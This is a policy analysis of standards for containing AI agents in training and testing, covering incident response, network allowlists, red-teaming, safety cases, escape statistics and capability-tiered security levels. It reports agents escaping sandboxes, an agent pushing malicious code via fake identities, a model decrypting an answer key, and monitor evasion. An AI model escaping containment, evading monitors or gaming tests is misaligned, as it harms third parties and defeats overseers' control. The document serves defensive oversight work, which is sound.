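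False alarms are disruptive. Japan AISI warns that organisations that cannot tell how far an incident extends may suspend entire systems unnecessarily. A graded response would reduce that disruption by suspending first the single run, then every agent with the same model or environment, and only then the whole programme. The standard would have to specify what triggers the move from one step to the next.

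Stopping the program may not end the danger, because any access tokens the agent obtained can stay valid. The agencies tell operators to revoke credentials that the agent accessed, but Mitiga's co-founder notes that this applies only to credentials the operator controls. Victims have to revoke their own, which they cannot do until someone tells them the credentials were accessed.

### Conditions for restart

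The recovery practice comes closest to a testable standard. In National Law Review's account, the operator rebuilds from verified copies of the model, code and tool settings, and patches or reports the weaknesses that the agent exploited. Before restarting, it checks that the monitors, logs, network list, shutdown mechanism and permission limits all work. It also verifies that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. An outsider could watch that replay and see whether the controls catch the agent's actions.

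A successful replay shows only that the new controls catch the old incident. OpenAI's agents found a new way out within a day of the July restart. A restart clause would therefore need to require a new search of the whole boundary for ways out, preferably by people who did not design the repair.

Incidents during training are unusual because the model may learn from them. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of giving up the behaviour. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect later. The aim is reasonable, but it is not obvious what evidence would prove that an operator had achieved it.

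The operator also has to document the recovery decision and the remaining risk it has accepted. One risk assessment may cover several runs, which saves work when the runs are alike. The standard would need to specify which changes (a new model, new tools, a different contractor) require a new assessment.

### Contractors, records and notification

When a contractor runs an evaluation, the model's logs may be with the developer, the sandbox logs with the contractor, and the network logs with a cloud provider. An investigator needs all three sets. Participants at the NIST workshop observed that vendors may control technical records and the means of repair, and ExecutiveGov reports that they saw a need for audit rights, notification clauses and commitments to supply evidence.

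The standard should require the parties to sign a table of responsibilities before the first run, with one named party for each control. A shared duty to "ensure isolation" lets each party assume the other has checked. The table should also name who must see the result of each check before the run can start.

According to National Law Review, the records that the agencies want operators to keep include rejected actions and tool calls, as well as time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that let an investigator reconstruct what the agent did. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, presumably because models from the same family may miss the same errors.

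The retention period matters because companies can take months to confirm a breach. Mitiga's co-founder says that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. By the co-founder's count, OpenAI's notice to Australia came just within that period, but Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. A victim that kept its logs for only 90 days could have deleted its evidence before it heard from Google. A standard might therefore require operators to keep records for at least a year. But long retention can conflict with privacy rules that require companies to minimise the data they hold, and National Law Review advises companies to resolve that conflict before an incident.

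Operators should tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target. They should meet their legal duties to report to CISA and law enforcement, then voluntarily share details of incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. The agencies want these voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Operators also need a way to receive outside reports, since a victim may notice an incident first, as Hugging Face did.

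A fixed deadline would make these duties easier to check. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report a security incident. The drafters would have to decide when the reporting period starts. If it starts when the operator discovers the incident, a company could avoid the deadline by not looking for incidents, so the standard would also have to set at least how often operators must search their logs.

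*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) begins with a preparatory phase, in which AI providers define which events count as incidents. Doing this in advance is valuable because a company already dealing with an embarrassing event has a strong incentive to define "incident" narrowly. The next steps are prompt notification of a government agency and then improvements to the providers' defences. The proposal draws on American rules for civil aviation, nuclear power and hazardous biological research.

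### From an aim to a testable clause

Several of the October practices depend on a phrase that two careful testers could read differently.

| What the agencies ask for | What a tester would need to know |
|---|---|
| Mechanisms to "rapidly" block, contain or terminate activity | How many seconds or minutes, counted from the action or from the alert |
| Single-use infrastructure "where possible" | Who decides that it is impossible, and what the operator must do instead |
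| A pause for similar agents | Whether "similar" refers to the model, the task or the environment |
| Preservation of weights and environments as far as an investigation needs | A minimum period, because nobody knows at the start what the investigation will need |
| Public disclosure as early as feasible | A deadline, and the event that starts the clock |

The advice on network access is a good candidate for a full clause. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting network access "via a strict allowlist where possible" and routing any necessary access through a monitored gateway. An allowlist names the permitted destinations and blocks everything else. The clause below is an illustration with example numbers, and no agency or standards body has proposed it.

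| Part of the clause | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Subject | The operator of any run in which an agent can execute code, if the model is unreleased or the operator has reduced its safeguards. The clause covers every machine the agent can use and every internal service those machines can reach. |
| Requirement | These machines and services connect only to destinations on a written list, and only through a gateway that records every attempt. Each entry has a purpose, an owner and an expiry date. |
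| Threshold | During the test, no connection reaches an unlisted destination, the gateway records every attempt, and staff receive an alert within five minutes. If the gateway fails, all traffic stops. |
| Test method | A tester from outside the project team, using the agent's own permissions, attempts 200 connections to unlisted destinations that the tester controls, starting from every type of machine and service covered. The tester then switches off the gateway and confirms that nothing gets through. The operator arranges this test before first use, after every network change and at least every three months. A short automated version precedes each run. |
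| Evidence | The list, a dated copy of the network settings, the gateway's log and a separate log from the test destinations. The operator keeps these for 12 months and gives an auditor access to them. |
| Exceptions | A named executive outside the project may add one destination for one run, for up to seven days, with written reasons and a person watching the traffic. The permission lapses automatically, and the operator reports every exception to its auditor. |

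The rule on exceptions replaces the phrase "where possible". An operator can still depart from the list, but every exception expires and needs a named person's approval. The receiving end keeps a separate log because a connection that bypassed the gateway would not appear in the gateway's own log.

Testing under this clause would very likely have found the open connection in the Irregular cases, since one of the tester's first attempts would have gone through. It would have done less to stop the Hugging Face attack. The tests would have covered the package service, but routine connection attempts do not uncover a previously unknown flaw. Finding one takes skilled testers with time to attack the environment, and even they may miss it. Even after two hundred blocked attempts, the next could succeed, and how much confidence those results justify is a statistical question.

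A permitted destination can also be a route out, for instance if it accepts uploads or forwards messages to other sites. A complete standard would need a second clause on what may cross a permitted connection and a third on tokens and accounts. With that detail, one line of the October practices could become several pages, which helps explain why the agencies left it out.

### Would tighter isolation make agents less useful?

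An agent that needs approval for every new website cannot do open-ended research. A programmer who must wait two days for a software package will be tempted to run the agent somewhere else, as Babcock and colleagues feared in 2017. Irregular also objects that evaluating a model without internet access may understate its abilities. A developer might then release a dangerous model because it looked harmless in a very secure test.

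In their May guidance on deployment, the six agencies advised putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, as quoted by TinyFish. That priority is therefore temporary, and a good containment standard could help end it.

As a compromise, a standard could let an agent act fairly freely when an operator can reverse the action and require approval when the operator cannot. Reading a stored copy of a web page, for example, is much easier to undo than sending an email, making a payment or publishing software. The distinction is imperfect, because an agent can learn something from a page and later misuse it, but it would let many ordinary tasks continue with little delay.

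Developers can build replicas of websites and company networks inside the sandbox for testing. Good replicas are expensive, and a model may notice that they are fake. Operators could therefore do most testing in replicas and use live connections only for questions that can't be settled in a replica, under the exceptions rule and with a person watching. This would not satisfy a tester who wants to know how a model behaves when nobody is watching. It still seems the better choice, because the extra realism benefits the developer while strangers bear much of the risk.

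Developers can also measure the loss of usefulness, so that a committee does not have to guess at it. They could give the same tasks to the same agent under loose and strict settings, then compare the results and the time taken. If strict isolation reduced the number of completed tasks by three per cent, the objection would be weak, but a reduction of half would be a reason to redesign the controls.

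### Would a published standard help attackers?

A standard has to be public for companies to adopt it and for outsiders to judge it. But a thief could learn from a detailed standard which defences to expect. A future model could learn the same about its own sandbox, because developers train models on large amounts of public text, which might include the standard.

One possible answer is to publish what the barrier must achieve and keep its configuration confidential. In the illustrative clause, the public could know that no test connection may reach an unlisted destination, while only the operator and its auditor would see the list, the network settings and the tester's exact attempts. Canary locations would certainly have to stay secret, because anyone who knew where these decoys were could avoid them.

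The October practices are already written at roughly this level of detail. They are marked TLP:CLEAR, meaning recipients may share them without restriction, and they recommend allowlists, canaries and monitored gateways in general terms. The agencies evidently judged that naming these defences would do more good than harm. An attacker able to threaten a frontier developer would expect a gateway anyway.

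Keeping test material confidential also makes it harder for a company to prepare only for the test. In July 2026, NIST launched a testbed programme that evaluates models on data withheld from developers, ExecutiveGov reports. A containment tester could withhold its attack scenarios in the same way and change them regularly.

This division solves only part of the problem, because some performance requirements are themselves useful to an attacker. If staff must receive an alert within five minutes, an attacker learns that it may have nearly five minutes to work. Drafters could publish a broad range and leave the exact figure to the auditor.

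Secrecy can also protect a bad configuration from criticism. Cryptographers generally want a system to remain secure even when an opponent knows everything about it except the key, partly because open designs attract people who find mistakes. A sandbox depends on many settings, and one wrong setting can make it fail, so publishing them all would be reckless. But if only the operator can see them, the public can rely only on the operator's word. Confidential configurations are acceptable only if an independent auditor can inspect them in full and report a failure without the operator's permission.

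## How could a containment system be tested against a standard?

A tester could inspect the system's design, score it against a checklist or attack it. The operator could then combine the results in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. These methods find different faults, but none can prove that a barrier will hold.

### Inspecting the design

Inspection is the cheapest method. An inspector reads the network diagram, the settings and the list of permissions, and asks what would happen if each part failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three barriers around models in training: sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. An inspector would check whether any single administrator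 account or shared service has access to all three, because the three barriers would then offer little more protection than one.

Inspection is a good way to find what a containment system lacks, such as a shutdown switch or a person responsible for the network, without running an experiment. An inspector can also check that the agent's task has a permitted solution, which many of the tasks in OpenAI's July evaluation did not.

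This method can fail because the running system may not match the design. Irregular's tests were designed to have no internet connection, so the design would have passed. Designs also go out of date. An OpenAI security engineer wrote in September that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the company's training environments. A standard could therefore require the inspector to compare the approved design with settings taken from the live machines shortly before the run.

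### Scored checklists

Inspectors can use a checklist to score a containment system in a way that lets others compare results. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project by georgebuilds from March 2026, divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host machine, computing resource limits, files, network access, credentials, control over destructive actions, and logging. Each layer gets a score from 0 to 4 for strength and from 0 to 3 for granularity, meaning how finely the operator can adjust the control.

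| Strength | Meaning | Example for network access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No control | The agent can connect to anything |
| 1 | The program can ignore the control | A setting asks the program to use a gateway |
| 2 | Software enforces the control, but an operator could reconfigure it | All traffic has to pass through a gateway |
| 3 | The core of the operating system enforces it, and nobody can undo it once it applies | The operating system refuses forbidden connections |
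| 4 | The thing to protect is absent from the sandbox | The sandbox has no network device |

Separate scores reveal gaps that an average would hide. E2B, a commercial sandbox, scores 4 for separation from the host but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read any secrets stored in the sandbox. According to georgebuilds, the most common setup combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, which gives a false sense of security.

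The taxonomy also sets thresholds for particular threats. A sandbox addresses data theft, for example, if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece, the chief executive of the software vendor Coder tried to score OpenAI's July test environment from public statements, but OpenAI had not disclosed enough to score most of it. The network layer appeared to score 2, which meets the threshold, but the agents still got out. A score describes the type of barrier, so it cannot rule out an unknown flaw in the software that enforces the barrier. A threshold of 2 may also be too low for models that are good at finding such flaws.

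I'd be wary of a standard that adopts the taxonomy's rule of taking the highest score at each layer when an operator combines products.

Adding a product can therefore never lower a score. But every product brings its own software, accounts and connections, and in July a supporting service gave OpenAI's agents a way out. A standard should score the assembled system. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an industry report on safeguards, notes that parts that work correctly alone can create new vulnerabilities in combination.

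Coder's chief executive found two other gaps. The taxonomy has no layer for responses to a containment failure, such as a shutdown, and it does not score how quickly an alert reaches a person. Nearly all the published scores come from product documentation rather than hands-on testing, although the project supplies a probe that can check them. The checklist is still useful for screening, because a tester who finds a zero in an essential layer can fail the system without running an attack.

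### Attacks by people and models

In red-teaming, testers attack a system with its owner's permission. The Frontier Model Forum lists internal teams, outside experts and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws) among the options. Bounties suit public products better than a training cluster, which strangers should not be able to reach.

AI models can try far more attacks on a containment system than human experts have time for. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had set its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found weaknesses in the network isolation, the separation between tasks, and the virtual machines, which OpenAI had already hardened. These findings contributed to the company's decision to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

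A successful attack proves a weakness exists, but a failed one is harder to interpret, because a better attacker, or the same one with another week, might have succeeded. A standard would need to specify the attacker's ability, tools, permissions and limits on time or computing power. Any attacking model should be at least as capable as the model the system will hold.

OpenAI suggests attacking every service the model in training could reach, including the store of saved web pages, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company also suggests using checkpoints from the same training run as attackers, after a safety analysis. This gives the attacker skills similar to those of the model being contained, but the attacker needs containment too. A misaligned attacker might also find a gap and not report it, which is a good reason to keep human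 testers.

Replaying old incidents is an easy, repeatable way to test monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in OpenAI's replay of the July attack, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox. However, agents in a recording cannot respond to the new controls, as live agents might.

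### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. In a safety case for containment, the main claim might be that no agent in a particular training run will reach an outside system. Supporting claims might be that the operator has searched properly for channels, that each barrier withstands an agent of the expected ability, and that a monitor will stop the run if a barrier fails. Each claim needs evidence from inspections, scores or attacks, so a reviewer can see which has the weakest support.

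The argument also has to cover how the barriers work together. Suppose tests suggest that a sandbox fails in one run in 1,000 and that a monitor misses one escape in 100. If these failures are independent, an agent escapes unnoticed in one run in 100,000. But an agent skilled enough to leave the sandbox may also be good at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor misses half of these escapes, the rate is one in 2,000, which is fifty times higher.

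OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because the complexity of new capabilities makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

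Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers would review the documentation, and each could veto a training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

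The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure this would be enough but thought full implementation would be far ahead of current practice, which seems fair. The main weakness is that the reviewers work for the company that wants the run to continue, and the people who write the case choose its evidence. A standard could require those writers to include every failed test and the best argument against their conclusion, and to show the case to an outside auditor.

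### How much do clean runs prove?

Suppose an agent has the same probability, *p*, of breaching containment in every run. The chance of *n* runs without a breach is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*, so that is the 95% upper bound on the breach rate after *n* runs without a breach. If the true rate were higher, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one breach.

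| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3 |

Even 3,000 test runs without an escape are weak evidence of containment for a developer that runs agents on a large scale. At a failure rate of 0.1%, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents would escape. At a rate of one in 10,000, the upper limit Irregular gives for its own incidents, a test of 3,000 runs would record no escapes about three times in four.

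The formula suits an agent's behaviour, which varies between runs, better than it suits a fixed network rule. A gateway that blocks an address once will probably block it again under the same settings. In the illustrative clause on network access, covering every type of machine and service therefore matters more than the number of connection attempts, which is set at 200.

Operators could also game the test by repeating it until they pass. With a true failure rate of 0.1%, a block of 3,000 runs has about a 5% chance of containing no failures. A company that tried 20 blocks would have a 64% chance of getting at least one such block to show an auditor. A standard could require operators to register each test before it starts and report every result. After a repair, the count of runs without a failure should restart from zero.

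### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent tries to solve a security challenge. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs, or 8.2% (95% interval about 4.5% to 14.4%).

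In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July 2026 and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

The 8.2% figure comes from test conditions that differed from normal use and probably raised the rate. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had not told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way, and errors in some task prompts made it seem that no permitted solution existed. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

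The overall figure also hides large differences between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate and approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (11% to 35%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.5% to 15%) |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% (upper bound about 7%) |

No agent escaped AISI's sandbox in 122 runs, but AISI found that none had tried to. The runs therefore provide almost no evidence of the sandbox's strength, although zero escapes in that many runs would seem to give an upper bound of about 2.5% on the escape rate. A standard should count serious attempts to break through a barrier rather than all runs.

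AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run. It is also checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

### What breaks the calculation?

The 3/*n* rule assumes that runs are independent. In AISI's test, one agent left public offers to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The ten runs were therefore not independent, and the real uncertainty is greater than the interval indicates.

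Statisticians adjust for such clusters by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs in each batch and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 clean runs in batches of 100 count as about 275 independent runs, so the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. If all the runs in a batch succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent results and the bound is about 10%.

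The operator cannot measure the correlation between runs from a test with no failures, so they have to prevent it or assume a value. A standard could require a fresh environment for every run, with no accounts or files left over from earlier runs. If the operator plans to use agents in large groups, the tester should also run groups of that size and count each group as one trial.

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Anthropic has seen a Claude model identify the benchmark it was taking and decrypt the answer key. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, which would make the measured failure rate too low, or it might behave worse if it decides that nothing around it is real. AISI has not established when its agents understood that their actions affected real people.

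OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress. A standard could require separate results for runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test. This would miss cases in which the model recognised the test but did not write that down. A tester who wants to test the barrier can reduce the problem by telling the model to try to escape. The result then depends mainly on the model's ability, though the model could still hold back.

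A new model can invalidate old test results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Similarly, AISI had judged internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough. A more capable model may find a route that no earlier model tried, so 3,000 clean runs with the old model give no bound for the new one.

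### When should a result expire?

OpenAI's response to the July attack shows how retesting might work. The company paused work in which models could run code or use internet-connected tools, then assessed each workload before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 7 August it concluded that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities and extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

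A fixed expiry date is simpler but less responsive. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company reconsiders its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, as Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* summarises it. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. The second rule matters more for containment, because a developer can train several models in six months. A standard could combine an expiry date with a list of triggers such as these:

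| Event | Possible minimum response |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a checkpoint with markedly higher capability scores | A full attack by a model at least as capable |
| A new tool, account or outside connection | An attack on the new channel and everything it can reach |
| A change to network settings or a shared service | An automated check before the next run |
| A control incident or near-miss involving the same component at any operator | A search for the same weakness, followed by a new attack |
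| Expiry of the last full test | A repeat of that test with current models and attack methods |

Retesting has to be proportionate to the change. OpenAI says its stricter requirements have already caused significant costs and delays to research. If every small change required 30,000 test runs, researchers might avoid reporting changes. But AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge while developers are still building a model, so checkpoints do need testing during training.

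### A comparable proposal for biological misuse

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has published a proposal for a similar problem. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations in response to the lack of any agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare, or how they should be strengthened as models improve.

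Developers would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report the results for each category of biological risk, along with how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. A containment standard needs a similar measure of how often the system blocks harmless activity, because an operator could otherwise pass by blocking everything.

The proposal calls for separate results for each major deployment configuration, since a company may offer the same model with different safeguards. The same applies to containment, because a result for a sandbox without internet access is weak evidence of how well the same model would be contained with a connection. Developers would also specify how safeguards become stricter as a model gives more biological help, even within one capability tier, and how they would reassess those safeguards after new findings.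 Vetted scientists could get fewer restrictions in return for more oversight.

A misuse benchmark is easier to share than a containment benchmark, because testers can put the same prompts to every company's model thousands of times. An attack on a sandbox may last for days, and every company's sandbox is different. A common containment test would have to standardise the attacker and its budget instead of a list of prompts.

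The proposal also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would show whether a deployment is adequate against different kinds of attacker. It is difficult to combine the results without letting a strong filter compensate for missing monitoring. The report has not been formally peer reviewed, and it acknowledges that current evaluations focus on safeguards in the model itself. Access controls and monitoring after deployment, which have most in common with containment, still lack comparable tests.

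## How should containment strengthen as models become more capable?

Containment should probably strengthen in steps, depending on what a model can do, what it can access and how freely it acts. No existing scale quite works this way. The best-known ones measure either how capable a thief is or how capable the model is, and most are vague about the barriers they require at their highest levels.

### What the existing scales measure

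RAND (2024), a research organisation, proposed five security levels for protecting model weights, each defined by the kind of attacker the defences should withstand. Level 1 should hold against amateurs and level 3 against crime syndicates or insiders, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. Level 5 is for a company that a state has made a priority target.

To build the levels, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. Experts then scored how feasible each method was for each kind of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND treated any score above 1 as plausible, and put the defence against a method in the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use that method. Eight of the methods were probably infeasible for the three weaker kinds of attacker but feasible for the stronger ones, so a company needs defences against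 those methods only at the upper levels.

RAND built this scale to address the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and left out misuse through a product's normal interface. A running agent is a different problem because it starts inside the boundary, with tools and permissions that a thief would have to steal. RAND thinks copying weights is easier to notice because they fill terabytes, but an agent can do harm with one short message. A company could guard its weights very well and still give an agent open internet access.

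The method itself may also work for containing agents. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since adapted it to research secrets, listing 44 attack methods and defining five new levels. A version for agents would have to treat the agent as the attacker.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) originally classified models. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the first version, in which ASL-1 covered narrow systems such as chess programs, ASL-2 the general-purpose models of the time, and ASL-3 models with certain dangerous abilities. Models at higher levels needed stricter containment. In October 2024, Anthropic redefined ASLs as sets of safeguards.

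The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, went further. ASLs now describe only the safeguards on present models. For future models, the policy sets four thresholds. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one covers the automation of research. For each threshold, Anthropic gives its own plan and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry.

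Anthropic's plans for itself can differ a good deal from its recommendations for the industry. For a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's level 4, but does not promise to meet that level unilaterally.

Anthropic cites competition as its reason. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its firm promises to delay a highly capable model apply when it has a clear lead, or when it has strong evidence that every leading rival can contain catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

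In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic noted in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always been able to revise its policy. That ability is a good argument for a standard whose text the company does not control.

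OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

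GPT-6 Astra was the first model to meet that definition. During its development OpenAI paused some training, tightened isolation and network controls, and held back a large training run until 28 August. For the release it trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, added monitors that check the model's reasoning and can stop an action, and limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) with the launch on 3 September.

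Google DeepMind sets thresholds called critical capability levels, which mark a heightened risk of severe harm in fields such as cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and AI research. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that most fields have only one threshold, and that the company pairs its thresholds with RAND's security levels and explains the pairings. But the company calls its misalignment thresholds exploratory, and these apply most directly to an agent that leaves its task.

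| Scale | What raises the level | Gap for a running agent |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | A stronger thief | An agent already has permission to act inside the boundary |
| Anthropic | Ability and, for one threshold, access and reliance | Few barriers specified in advance for future models |
| OpenAI | Ability in a tracked field | An internal test of a High model is not a release |
| Google DeepMind | Ability in a tracked field | Misalignment thresholds are exploratory |

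### Do the frameworks define containment at each threshold?

Stelling and colleagues, writing for the non-profit SaferAI, graded the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

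Here the study used "containment" more narrowly than usual, to mean security controls that stop a model from being stolen or from copying itself out. It scored frameworks separately on how well they stated the strength required at each capability threshold and how well they described the controls the company would use. Few did well on both. Meta scored 75% for required strength, which it stated by capability level, but 10% for describing controls. OpenAI scored 10% for required strength and 40% for controls. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90% for required strength, though SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Amazon scored highest on controls, with 74%, thanks to nearly three pages on its security systems, while xAI and Naver scored zero.

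The companies' plans tended to become less detailed as the hazard rose. Anthropic described its ASL-2 measures across six categories, gave only general outcomes for ASL-3, and set no containment requirement for ASL-4. OpenAI described its measures for High in detail but not those for Critical. No company proved that its measures would meet its thresholds, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had any substantial plan for outside checks.

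These grades measure documents, so a company with strong barriers and a thin framework would score badly. The grading also took judgement, because the line between a "partial" and a "moderate" answer is unclear. Still, outsiders can learn what a company has promised only from its published text.

The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic has since changed the policy. The current version might score better on required strength because it refers to RAND's level 4, but that reference is in its recommendations to industry. It would probably score no better on measures for future models, since Anthropic now avoids listing them. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. The other ten scores describe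 texts from 2025 or earlier and may also be out of date.

Even a scale defined by attackers can be weakened without changing its labels. In May 2025 Anthropic kept the name ASL-3 but removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people that level of security had to stop. It reasoned that the relevant weapons threat came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, so the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. That may be right for that threat, but RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

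### Four rules for setting the level

A standard could use fixed steps, as most existing scales do. When a model crosses a threshold, the operator has to install a stated set of barriers, so staff know what to build and auditors know what to look for. But a model just below a threshold may be almost as dangerous as one just above it, and a developer has a reason to find that its model falls just below. Abilities also grow unevenly, so a model can be excellent at hacking and mediocre at biology. Anthropic gave up a commitment to define tests for each next level partly because its thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Separate steps for each hazard would help.

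A continuous rule would replace the steps with a formula, as some rules for reactors and explosives do. Suppose society accepts an expected loss of *L* a year from escapes. An operator makes *n* runs a year, the agent seriously tries to get out in a share *a* of them, and an escape causes average damage *D*. The barrier may then fail in at most this share of attempts:

*p* = *L* / (*n* × *a* × *D*)

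With an accepted loss of $1 million, a million runs, attempts in one run in 1,000 and damage of $10 million per escape, the barrier may fail once in 10,000 attempts. If the next model could do ten times as much damage, the limit falls to one in 100,000. By the 3/*n* rule for clean tests, the tester would need 300,000 serious attempts without a failure, up from 30,000. (All of these figures are invented.)

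Nobody knows *a* or *D* well enough to use this formula directly. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, with decoys that let a model attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, pursued the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. If an operator put that zero into the formula, any barrier would be good enough for Astra, the more capable model. Assuming that every run is an attempt would be safer, but the barrier in the example above would then have to fail no more than once in ten million attempts, which nobody could confirm by testing.

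Under a margin rule, the barrier has to withstand attacks by the strongest model available, with a margin of safety. For example, a tester might give the attacking model ten times the computing time that the contained model will have. The requirement then rises automatically whenever a better attacker appears. The rule works less well for an unreleased model that is stronger than any model available to attack the barrier.

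Margins are also hard to measure. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between a tested model and a dangerous threshold. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024, and its record of policy changes acknowledges that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). In September 2024, Kasirzadeh had argued for larger buffers at the higher levels. Uncertainty is a good reason for a bigger margin, but an auditor cannot check a margin that nobody can measure. Defining the margin by the attacker's hours or computing budget avoids this problem, because an auditor can check those against a bill.

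Comparisons with other models have the opposite effect in some company policies. According to Stelling and colleagues, the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks they graded allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor had already released a similarly dangerous model without such safeguards. One reckless developer can therefore lower what these policies require of other companies.

The last rule provisionally puts a new model at a high level and moves it down only after tests. RAND similarly suggested that operators might apply security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. OpenAI tightened its monitoring of Astra in August, when it had concluded only that it could not rule out critical abilities, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It did not confirm the Critical rating until 1 September.

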